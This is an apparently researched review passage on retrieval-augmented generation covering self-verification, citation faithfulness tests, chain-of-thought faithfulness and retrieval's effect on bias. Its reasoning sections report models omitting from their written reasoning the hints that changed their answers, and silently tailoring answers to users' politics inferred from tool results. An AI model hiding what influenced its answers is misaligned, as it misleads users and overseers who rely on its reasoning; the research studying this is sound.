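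Chain-of-Verification can only correct a mistake if the model already has the correct information. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the model may confirm a wrong answer.

Reviewing an answer can also make it worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some earlier researchers found that self-correction helped, but they used the correct answers to decide when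 to stop, which protected right answers from revision.

These results are compatible with the gains from Chain-of-Verification. A model may recall a birthplace when asked directly, but it has no similarly simple way to find an error in a calculation.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested recall more directly by having models write true sentences, change one detail to make each false, and judge both versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of its false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned first. It caught more than 80% in geography and business, but fewer than 40% in topics such as people and entertainment. Detection was better for subjects with more Wikipedia page views, which suggests that reasoning helps a model use what it knows. The models were already old when the study appeared, so its percentages are weak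 evidence about current ones.

### Deleting claims that fail the citation test

Checking a claim against retrieved passages does not require the model to remember the answer. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built a system that does this with small open models:

1. The model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. A separate program deletes each statement that its cited passages do not support.
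2. The model reads each passage alone and answers the question from it if the passage looks useful. The program again deletes unsupported statements.
3. The model merges the surviving statements and keeps their citations.

Qian and colleagues also ran the system without the checking program, using Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous factual questions. Citation recall, the share of statements that their cited passages fully support, was 81.1% with the program and 71.0% without it. The program therefore cut the unsupported share by roughly a third, from about 29% to 19%. Citation F1, which also penalizes unnecessary or irrelevant citations, was 77.7 with the program and 68.9 without it. The answers contained 41.6% of the expected short answers either way.

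Automatic citation scores usually come from the same kind of program that did the checking, so they could be too high, because both programs might miss the same errors. But Qian and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a large general model, as the checker on 200 questions. Citation F1 was 79.2, almost as high as the 80.1 with the specialized program, so the gain probably does not depend entirely on the checker and scorer being similar.

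When Llama 3 8B checked its own statements, the score was only 73.0. Llama is about the same size as the specialized program, so size does not explain the gap. The gap may come from the program's training for this task, or from Llama repeating misreadings it made while writing.

On open-ended "how" and "why" questions, the full system's answers included fewer of the expected points than those of the best alternatives, but its citation F1 was on average 11.4 points higher than that of the best alternative for each model.

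### Checking medical answers fact by fact

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) added a claim-by-claim check to a system that already used retrieval. GPT-4o answered each question from seven passages of medical guidelines, then split its answer into facts, usually about seven. For each fact, the system retrieved seven more passages, and GPT-4o labeled the fact true or false. It rewrote the false ones, repeating the check up to three times, and then revised the whole answer. The check also accepted details from the question, so it would not reject a patient's age because the guidelines did not mention it.

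The researchers tested the system on 215 questions. They used 50 on prostate cancer to develop it and a separate 60 on prostate and breast cancer to test it. Another 40 were based on real patients whose cases had gone to a tumor board, a meeting where specialists discuss treatment. The other 65 came from an existing set of neurology questions. The table converts the published percentages of improved and worsened answers into counts:

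| Questions | Wrong facts caught | Hallucinations caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set (50) | 78% | 50% | 10 | 4 |
| Test set (60) | 47% | 38% | 6 | 0 |
| Tumor board (40) | 46% | 25% | 20 | 3 |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 0% | 5 | 2 |

Overall, the check improved 41 answers and made nine worse. "Wrong facts" includes inaccuracies and other faults as well as hallucinations, which Vladika and colleagues define as false statements that contradict established knowledge. The percentages for hallucinations are imprecise because only about 2% of the 404 facts in the test set, or around eight, were hallucinations.

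The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the study's abstract comes from MedGemma 27B, a medical model, on the development questions. The main system, which used GPT-4o, never detected more than half of the hallucinations.

Finding errors was harder than correcting them. When the check correctly flagged a fact, the rewrite improved it in at least 92% of cases on every set. But the check also flagged some correct facts, and on the tumor board questions, 17% of these became false when GPT-4o rewrote them. Other answers got worse because the new passages were less relevant.

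Four physicians judged the test set results without seeing one another's ratings, and a fifth settled ties. All four agreed in 85% of cases. A single medically trained scientist rated the tumor board answers, supervised by the doctor who had written the system's prompts, so the largest improvement comes from a less independent assessment. The improvement is still plausible, because these cases were more complex than the other questions and no guideline passage contained a ready-made answer.

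In development, the check also caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when it searched again for each fact than when it used the original seven passages. But GPT-4.1's ratings of how faithful GPT-4o's answers to the development questions were to their context averaged 88% both before and after checking. Those ratings are the study's closest measure of support, so there is stronger evidence that the check corrected wrong facts than that it reduced unsupported claims.

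### Newer models and self-review

Vladika and colleagues also tried a method called self-refine, in which a model comments on its own answer and then revises it, without a new search. They compared it with fact-checking on 135 questions from a test of whether answers follow medical guidelines:

| Model | Initial score | After fact-checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
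| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Self-refine improved every model tested. Compared with fact-checking, it worked about as well for recent Gemini models, significantly better for GPT-4o, and significantly worse for the small Llama model, which presumably had less knowledge to draw on.

This result looks more hopeful than those of Huang and colleagues, but the test scored whether answers met guideline criteria. A revised answer could score higher by including more recommendations, even if it kept every unsupported claim. Huang and colleagues also found that a review can appear to help because its prompt explains the task better than the original prompt. In one writing task, answers to a clearer first prompt scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

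### Looking for what an answer left out

In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) tested four additions to a retrieval system in all 16 combinations. With each combination, two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3, answered 24 questions about five long public documents, including the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Of the 768 planned runs, 759 received scores. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each answer with a reference and rated its accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5.

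The most effective addition was a completeness check. A small model splits the question into parts and marks each as covered, partly covered or missing in the draft. If the draft has important gaps, the system searches for the missing parts and writes the answer again.

| Addition | Average change in score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | +0.39 | +0.48 |
| Search guided by the table of contents | +0.18 | +0.22 |
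| Splitting the question before searching | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Adding neighboring passages | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The effect size is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores. Only the first two effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The completeness check alone raised the average score from 3.60 to 4.31, which was higher than the score for any combination without it. Two human raters and two other AI judges gave lower scores overall, but the completeness check was still the most effective addition when Chong recalculated the results using either AI judge's scores.

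Chong concludes that verification matters more than improving retrieval. However, the completeness check triggers another search, so its benefit may come partly from the extra passages.

The test also measured answer quality, not unsupported claims. Ratings for accuracy rose along with those for completeness, so the check did more than make answers longer. But it is designed to find missing parts, and an unsupported statement can fill a gap. If the benefits office's draft gave the spring review as the reason for the change, the check could mark the reason as covered even if nothing supported it.

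### Training a model to judge its own work

A comparison by Xia and colleagues suggests that learning to select evidence improves a model's citations. They trained one version of Llama 2 7B on questions, retrieved passages and answers, and another on the same kind of material plus written reasoning. On ambiguous factual questions, citation recall, the share of statements supported by their citations, was 45.4% for the first version and 70.8% for the second. Some of the improvement may come from citing more often, because statements without citations count as unsupported. The two versions were almost equally accurate on another set of questions, about people and things of varying popularity.

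The 7B version of Self-RAG had similar citation recall in the same comparison, at 67.8%. Its ability to judge came indirectly from GPT-4, which labeled examples to train a critic model. The critic then labeled the text that Asai and colleagues used to train the writing model. Xia and colleagues also used GPT-4, to write 10,000 examples of reasoning. They report discarding any with a wrong final answer or poor citations, which left 2,000.

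A model trained to judge answers in one subject may not judge them well in another. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models*, found that Self-RAG's critic was unsuitable for biomedical text and trained a new one. Their system was on average 7.2 percentage points more accurate on medical multiple-choice questions than the best open model of similar or smaller size, but they did not count unsupported claims.

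If the self-reasoning model classifies all the passages as irrelevant, it answers from what it learned in training, which would be risky for questions about private records.

### Cost, delay and shared mistakes

The medical fact-check used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. Chong's completeness check by itself raised the average response time from 78 to 169 seconds. A doctor preparing for a meeting might accept that delay, but a caseworker with a claimant on the phone might not. The check added 0.65 points on questions that needed exhaustive lists but only 0.09 on the easiest ones, so running it only on difficult questions could save much of the time.

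Adding checks helps only if they make different mistakes. In the worked example, one check left two unsupported claims. A second check with the same catch rate would remove one of them on average if its errors were independent of the first's, but neither if it misread the evidence in the same way. Using a different model as the checker, or hiding the draft from it as in Chain-of-Verification, may reduce this overlap but cannot guarantee independence.

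The writer and the checker can also rely on the same bad source. In the earlier nursing example, a checker that searched the same collection could retrieve the outdated guideline again and approve the advice.

### Which checks to add to retrieval

Using a separate program to check each claim against its cited passages has the clearest evidence for reducing unsupported claims. VeriCite measures the effect of this program separately and shows little loss of correct answers, but only for a small model on one kind of question. Training a model to select and explain its evidence also has good support, but the main test used Llama 2, which is now very old.

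Fact-checking with new searches is promising for complex medical questions. It corrected about half of the wrong facts outside the development set, but at a high cost. A completeness check is worth adding when answers tend to leave things out, but it needs a separate test of whether the claims are supported. Written reasoning and self-review may improve an answer in other ways, but there is little reason to rely on them alone to reduce unsupported claims.

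None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026 to write the answers. Those models probably make fewer unsupported claims to begin with, so before turning on a check, a hospital or benefits office would need to measure how many sound claims it removes.

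## Whether citations and justifications make a system less opaque

Suppose the benefits office's model now correctly gives the claimant's new wages as the reason for the smaller payment and cites record C. The citation makes the system less opaque only if the model used record C to reach its answer and the caseworker opens the record and checks it. If the model reached its answer in some other way, the citation misstates where the answer came from. A caseworker who never opens the record learns very little even from an accurate citation. Both conditions also apply when a model writes out its reasons.

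### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, which is what the audits of Google's AI Overviews measured. It is faithful if the model relied on that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model might take the answer "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cite that document. Or it might produce the answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are the same either way, so a reader cannot tell which process produced them.

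In some systems, a second program adds citations by matching the model's finished sentences to passages. These citations justify the answer after the fact, so they cannot show what the model used to write it. When a model writes citations as part of its answer, they may reflect what it used, but nothing guarantees this.

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited passage should lead the model to change its statement or draw on other evidence, and adding irrelevant material elsewhere should leave the citation where it was. They tested the second prediction.

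### The planting test

The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them. Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for this kind of task, with questions from real users and passages from Wikipedia.
2. The researchers copy a fragment of the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
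3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that fragment.

The words "Emperor penguin" alone do not identify the biggest penguin, so a model that cites passages for their content has no reason to cite the altered passage. Command R+ cited it in 57% of cases when the fragment was in a passage it had classified as relevant but not cited, and in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the fragment was in a random passage, which suggests that matching words rarely led to a citation unless the passage was also on topic. These percentages cover only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, about two thirds of the total.

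Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, they asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

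They also added a control, because a model might cite a passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The table shows the effect when they planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited:

| Question set | Source of passages | Claims whose citation moved | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
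| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control does not explain why these figures are so far below 57%. In this version of the test, the rate without planted words is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely token, so it repeats its original answer.

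Different counting methods explain only part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan included cases where the original statement did not reappear. If Wallat and colleagues had included those cases and counted them all as failures to cite the altered passage, their 57% would have fallen to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the prompt or the choice of fragment, which nobody has tested separately. The low figure for RAGTruth also shows that the rate depends on the material, so a result from one question set is not a fixed property of a model.

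The control did matter when the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen only passages it cited. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so that high rate alone is not evidence of post-rationalization.

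### What a moved citation proves

The cartoon summary did not mention Heath Ledger until the researchers altered it, so it is very unlikely to be where the model got his name. The test therefore shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have relied on the passage about Ledger both times and cited the wrong passage only the second time. Citations moved for 14.0% of claims in the test, but the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

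Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions when it cited the altered passage. The instructions in the prompt were to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words. Reading a sample of the cases would help show how often this explanation fits, but they have not done that.

Passing the test also proves little. A model could answer from memory and then carefully pick the passage that best supports its answer. Its citation would be post-rationalized even though it would not move. The 2.9% for RAGTruth is therefore not evidence that the model used its sources there.

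Researchers could learn more by testing the first prediction, replacing Ledger's name in the cited passage with another actor's to see whether the answer changes. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the altered passage, the citation would be wrong about where the answer came from. Even then, the model might normally rely on the passage and fall back on memory only when the passage looks wrong.

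It is easier to tell whether a model drew on its prompt or its training data when the facts come from private records. A claimant's wages, for example, are not in the training data, so a model that states them correctly almost certainly got them from the prompt. If several records in the prompt mention the wages, a caseworker may still not know which one the model used.

### Rewarding correct answers or faithful reasoning

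Developers now train some models to search by rewarding them for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such systems, trained from the same Qwen model, to see whether this training also improved their citations. They found no improvement, which is unsurprising because the training didn't reward citing the right passage. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. But the researchers gave every system the same five passages instead of letting it search, so the results might differ in normal use.

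In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had another model judge whether each piece of reasoning that such systems write between searches properly used what the last search had found. On questions that require several facts, Search-R1, one of the systems Khan and Bhuyan tested, scored only 0.564 out of 1. Xu, Wu and colleagues then trained a system with extra rewards for faithful reasoning. It scored about 14% higher than a comparable version of Search-R1 and also answered more questions correctly.

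This suggests that developers can improve faithfulness by rewarding it directly. However, the judge only compared texts. A model could summarize a passage accurately in its reasoning and still take its answer from memory.

### Whether written reasons mention what changed the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning includes that influence.

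*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and others showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

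Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% for those citing a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for those stating that the model had given the same answer before.

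DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have been updated. Another way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the percentages depend heavily on the method. But both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

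A person who sees only the final answer will miss even more. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

Even when someone can read the whole chain of thought, they may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping small models after each step and letting them finish the problem 50 times. They defined a step's importance as

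importance = P(final answer | reasoning including the step) − P(final answer | reasoning before the step)

While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have placed point A wrongly. The two remarks look equally important, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline, but far worse than the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong but only a little when it was right.

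### Influences that arrive in retrieved documents

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval to test hints that arrive in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. One scenario is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The material reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative, and the researchers check whether the answer takes the user's side and whether the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

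All 15 open-weight models stated this less often when the same text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary gave it directly.

Some of the gap between tool results and user messages may be harmless, because an answer can match the user's politics by coincidence, in which case there is no decision to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the material, but some matches could still be coincidences. If models attend less to tool results, more of their matching answers will be coincidences. The result is still a warning for systems with retrieval, because the reasoning may be least likely to include influences that the user did not type in and may not know about.

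Asking for openness did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. For seven models, this narrowed the gap in how often they followed a preference without saying so, but for four it widened the gap. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

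The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna look for tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the preference came from a tool.

### The case for imperfect reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's calculations are spread across a huge number of weights, so any short written explanation must leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint may still have helped produce the answer.

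To test this, they separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning. They measured the indirect effect by keeping the original question and substituting the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hinted question, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

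indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If substituting only the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. In three small models given a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on every question set, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

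Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write their reasoning many times. With 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or data labels. Only 36% of the mentions reported by the program that judged these texts were real, so with enough attempts it will probably report one by mistake. However, this would not explain why the results barely changed for the other hints.

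These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer, but they do not fully resolve the complaint about opacity. If a model adjusts its argument to agree with a professor and never mentions the professor, the argument may have produced the answer, but a reader will still be wrong about why the model argued that way. If the model mentions the professor in only one of 16 attempts, a reader who sees a single attempt will probably miss the mention.

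The best case for reading a model's reasoning is that it can reveal problems even when it is incomplete. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Du and colleagues cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A forbidden shortcut in the reasoning is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of anything suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

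### Whether readers check

A faithful citation still does little for a reader who ignores it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people in March 2024 to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got citations picked at random from searches for earlier participants' questions.

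Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. The researchers searched for sources after the chatbot had written its answers, so none of the citations were faithful, but they still raised trust.

The evidence is weak for Ding and colleagues' claim that even random citations raised trust. In their analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could easily explain a gain that small. The finding that relevant citations raised trust more than random ones is better supported.

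Participants rarely looked at the sources. They moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and only 42% of those who saw citations ever did this. The share of answers they properly checked was presumably lower, because people can hover over a link without reading the page. However, participants were asking questions for a small payment, and someone with a medical or legal problem might be more careful.

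People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. The lower ratings therefore don't show that checking reduced trust. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less, so even an irrelevant web address seems to have given them little warning.

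Sarkar and colleagues note that readers seldom have the time, expertise or motivation to check every claim, and worry that a "supported" label will discourage them from checking. They suggest that interfaces show whether a statement is a direct quotation, a paraphrase or an inference, so that readers know which statements to check most carefully. This is only a proposal, and showing people more information can backfire. In the apartment-price experiment described earlier, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

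### When checking the answer is enough

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, distinguish tracing a claim to its evidence from explaining how a system produced it. A reader can often do the first without the second. If the caseworker opens record C, sees the new wages and confirms that the rules count them as income, they have good grounds for accepting the answer, and it hardly matters whether the model used the record or guessed.

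Checking a cited document is enough when it can settle the question and the reader can find and understand it. Peng and Feng point out that a link may be useless to someone who faces a paywall, specialist language or a long search. Even if a citation is correct and faithful, a patient may be unable to judge whether a medical trial applies to them.

The reader also needs to know that the answer leaves out nothing important. Suppose another record in the claimant's file shows the office had agreed to ignore these wages until June. Record C would still support the model's answer, but the payment should not have fallen in May. The caseworker could find this by searching the file, but not by checking the citation.

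People also cannot learn why a system treated someone as it did just by checking its sources. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant and correctly cites a two-year gap in their employment. A hiring manager can confirm the gap, but cannot tell from the citation whether the model would have recommended rejecting someone else with the same gap. To find out, the manager would have to change the applicant's name or other details and run the application again.

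## Whether retrieval and reasoning reduce bias

To find out whether retrieval reduces a system's bias, researchers have to test the system with and without the retrieved documents. The results of these tests conflict, partly because researchers used different documents and counted different things as bias.

### How documents can change bias

Retrieval can change a system's bias at each stage. The corpus may contain more about one group than another, and the search may favour that group further when it ranks the records. The model then weighs the passages it receives against what it learned in training.

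Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured these effects using questions with no right answer. One set asked for a person whose work in a given occupation had an impact and offered a man and a woman who both qualified, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. About 75% of the short Wikipedia biographies in the corpus were of men, and the search ranked a man's biography first for 90% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the man 54% of the time without retrieval, 90% with one retrieved biography and 83% with five.

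The same model became less biased on political questions, where the corpus had equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. It chose the liberal answer 86% of the time without retrieval and about 63% with five retrieved statements. In both tests, retrieval moved Llama's answers towards the mix of documents it received. This reduced bias when the documents were more balanced than the model and increased it when they were less balanced.

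Refusals can hide this effect because they count as zero on the scale, which runs from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative). Mistral 7B refused 65.5% of the questions without retrieval and only 4.5% with five retrieved statements. Its overall score moved from −0.225 to −0.365, which looks like more bias. But among the questions it answered, its score went from about −0.65 to −0.38, so its answers became more balanced. Fewer refusals could still be unwelcome if the developer wanted the model to stay out of political arguments.

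Zhao and colleagues approximate the combined effect with an equation:

output bias ≈ w₁ × bias of first passage + w₂ × bias of second passage + … + model's own bias

The weights measure how strongly a passage in each position affects the model. Suppose the model's own bias is −0.2 and the weights for two passages are 0.5 and 0.3. If the passages are balanced on average, the output bias stays at −0.2. To cancel it using the first position alone, the search would have to give that position an average bias of +0.4, which means choosing a document from the other side 70% of the time. An unbiased answer can therefore require retrieving more documents from one side. The equation predicted the measured bias well in most settings but poorly for the Gemma model with five biographies.

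### Corpora filled with stereotypes

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, built a corpus of 64,142 sentences that each state a stereotype or its reverse, such as that women can't drive or that men can't. They tested 16 models on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. For questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell, they calculated

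bias score = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all questions

The table gives some of their scores for gender, as percentages, with ten retrieved sentences:

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped sentences | Mixed sentences | Counter-stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
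| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Retrieving stereotyped sentences raised the score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. With the mixed collection, the score rose for eight models and fell for eight. The reliable increase therefore came from the stereotypes, not from retrieval itself.

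The largest Qwen model was almost neutral on its own but became biased when given stereotyped sentences. A model that passes a bias test on its own therefore needs to be tested again with the documents it will use.

The documents had much less effect when the question itself contained the answer. The risk is greatest when a system lacks the evidence to answer, which is also when models tend to make unsupported claims.

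Stereotyped documents also increased gender bias in other languages. The average bias score across five models rose from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. Age bias in Japanese did not rise. The researchers had machine-translated the sentences from English, which lost some nuance.

An organization can't predict how retrieval will affect bias just by counting stereotyped sentences. From the mixed collection, BM25 word matching returned 46% stereotyped sentences, while Contriever, a vector search, returned 59%. Yet GPT-3.5's bias score was higher with BM25 (17.4) than with Contriever (9.8).

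### Ordinary documents

Few organizations would search a list of stereotypes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used Wikipedia and ordinary web pages instead. They showed seven models 1,000 stereotyped statements and counted how often each model agreed. They also measured accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. These are the results with web pages and BM25:

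| Model | Agreed with stereotypes, no retrieval | Agreed, with retrieval | Accuracy, no retrieval | Accuracy, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 34.0% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
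| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 31.7% |

Retrieval made all seven models more accurate, but the three with up to 8 billion parameters also agreed with more stereotypes. The pattern was similar with Wikipedia, except that Mistral agreed with slightly fewer stereotypes when using BM25. These results are good evidence that retrieval can make a system more accurate but less fair.

The cause is less certain. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that small models cannot recognize or correct for bias in the documents. But the right answer to every question was "no", so a small model that said "yes" more often because long passages confused it would also look more biased. Also asking the models about the opposite statements would have helped separate these explanations.

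Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found less bias with retrieval in Llama 3 8B, a model that had done worse with retrieval in the agreement test. They gave it sentences with a blank, such as one about Julius rescuing people in distress, and had it choose between "men" and "women". The score for each sentence was

bias score = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word))

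Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 2.72 for one sentence means that the stereotyped word is about 15 times as likely as the other word. The table gives the overall scores with five passages from Wikipedia or from a sample of web text:

| How the model answered | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| After written reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

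Without written reasoning, retrieval lowered the score for nine of ten kinds of bias but raised the score for socioeconomic bias from 2.07 to about 2.5. Retrieval also lowered overall bias in two tests of longer generated text.

Parihar and Cheng ran many tests, but their evidence is limited because they used only two small models and ran each experiment once. The smaller differences could be due to chance. On the fill-in-the-blank test, the second model, Mistral 7B, became slightly more biased with retrieval. Its score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web text.

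### Why the experiments disagree

These findings can all be true. A planted sentence about women drivers bears directly on a question about them and points towards the stereotyped answer. An ordinary encyclopedia passage usually does not settle such a question, so it may only make the model less sure of its first choice.

A model can lower its score on Parihar and Cheng's measure by becoming less sure, without becoming fairer overall. Their formula counts a preference for the stereotyped word but treats a preference for the other word as zero. Suppose the difference in log probability is 2 towards the stereotyped word in one sentence and 2 towards the other word in a second sentence. The average score is 1. If retrieval halves both differences, the score falls to 0.5, but the model still prefers the stereotyped word in the first sentence and the other word in the second. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's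 formula would give zero both before and after retrieval.

Agreeing with a stereotype is also a different task from filling in a blank, so Llama 3 8B could agree with more stereotyped statements when given documents and still have a weaker preference for stereotyped words. Neither result shows how the model would treat job applicants.

### Bias after written reasoning

In Parihar and Cheng's experiment, written reasoning alone barely changed the bias score, which went from 2.72 to 2.77. Retrieval lowered bias when the model answered directly but raised it by a large amount when the model reasoned first.

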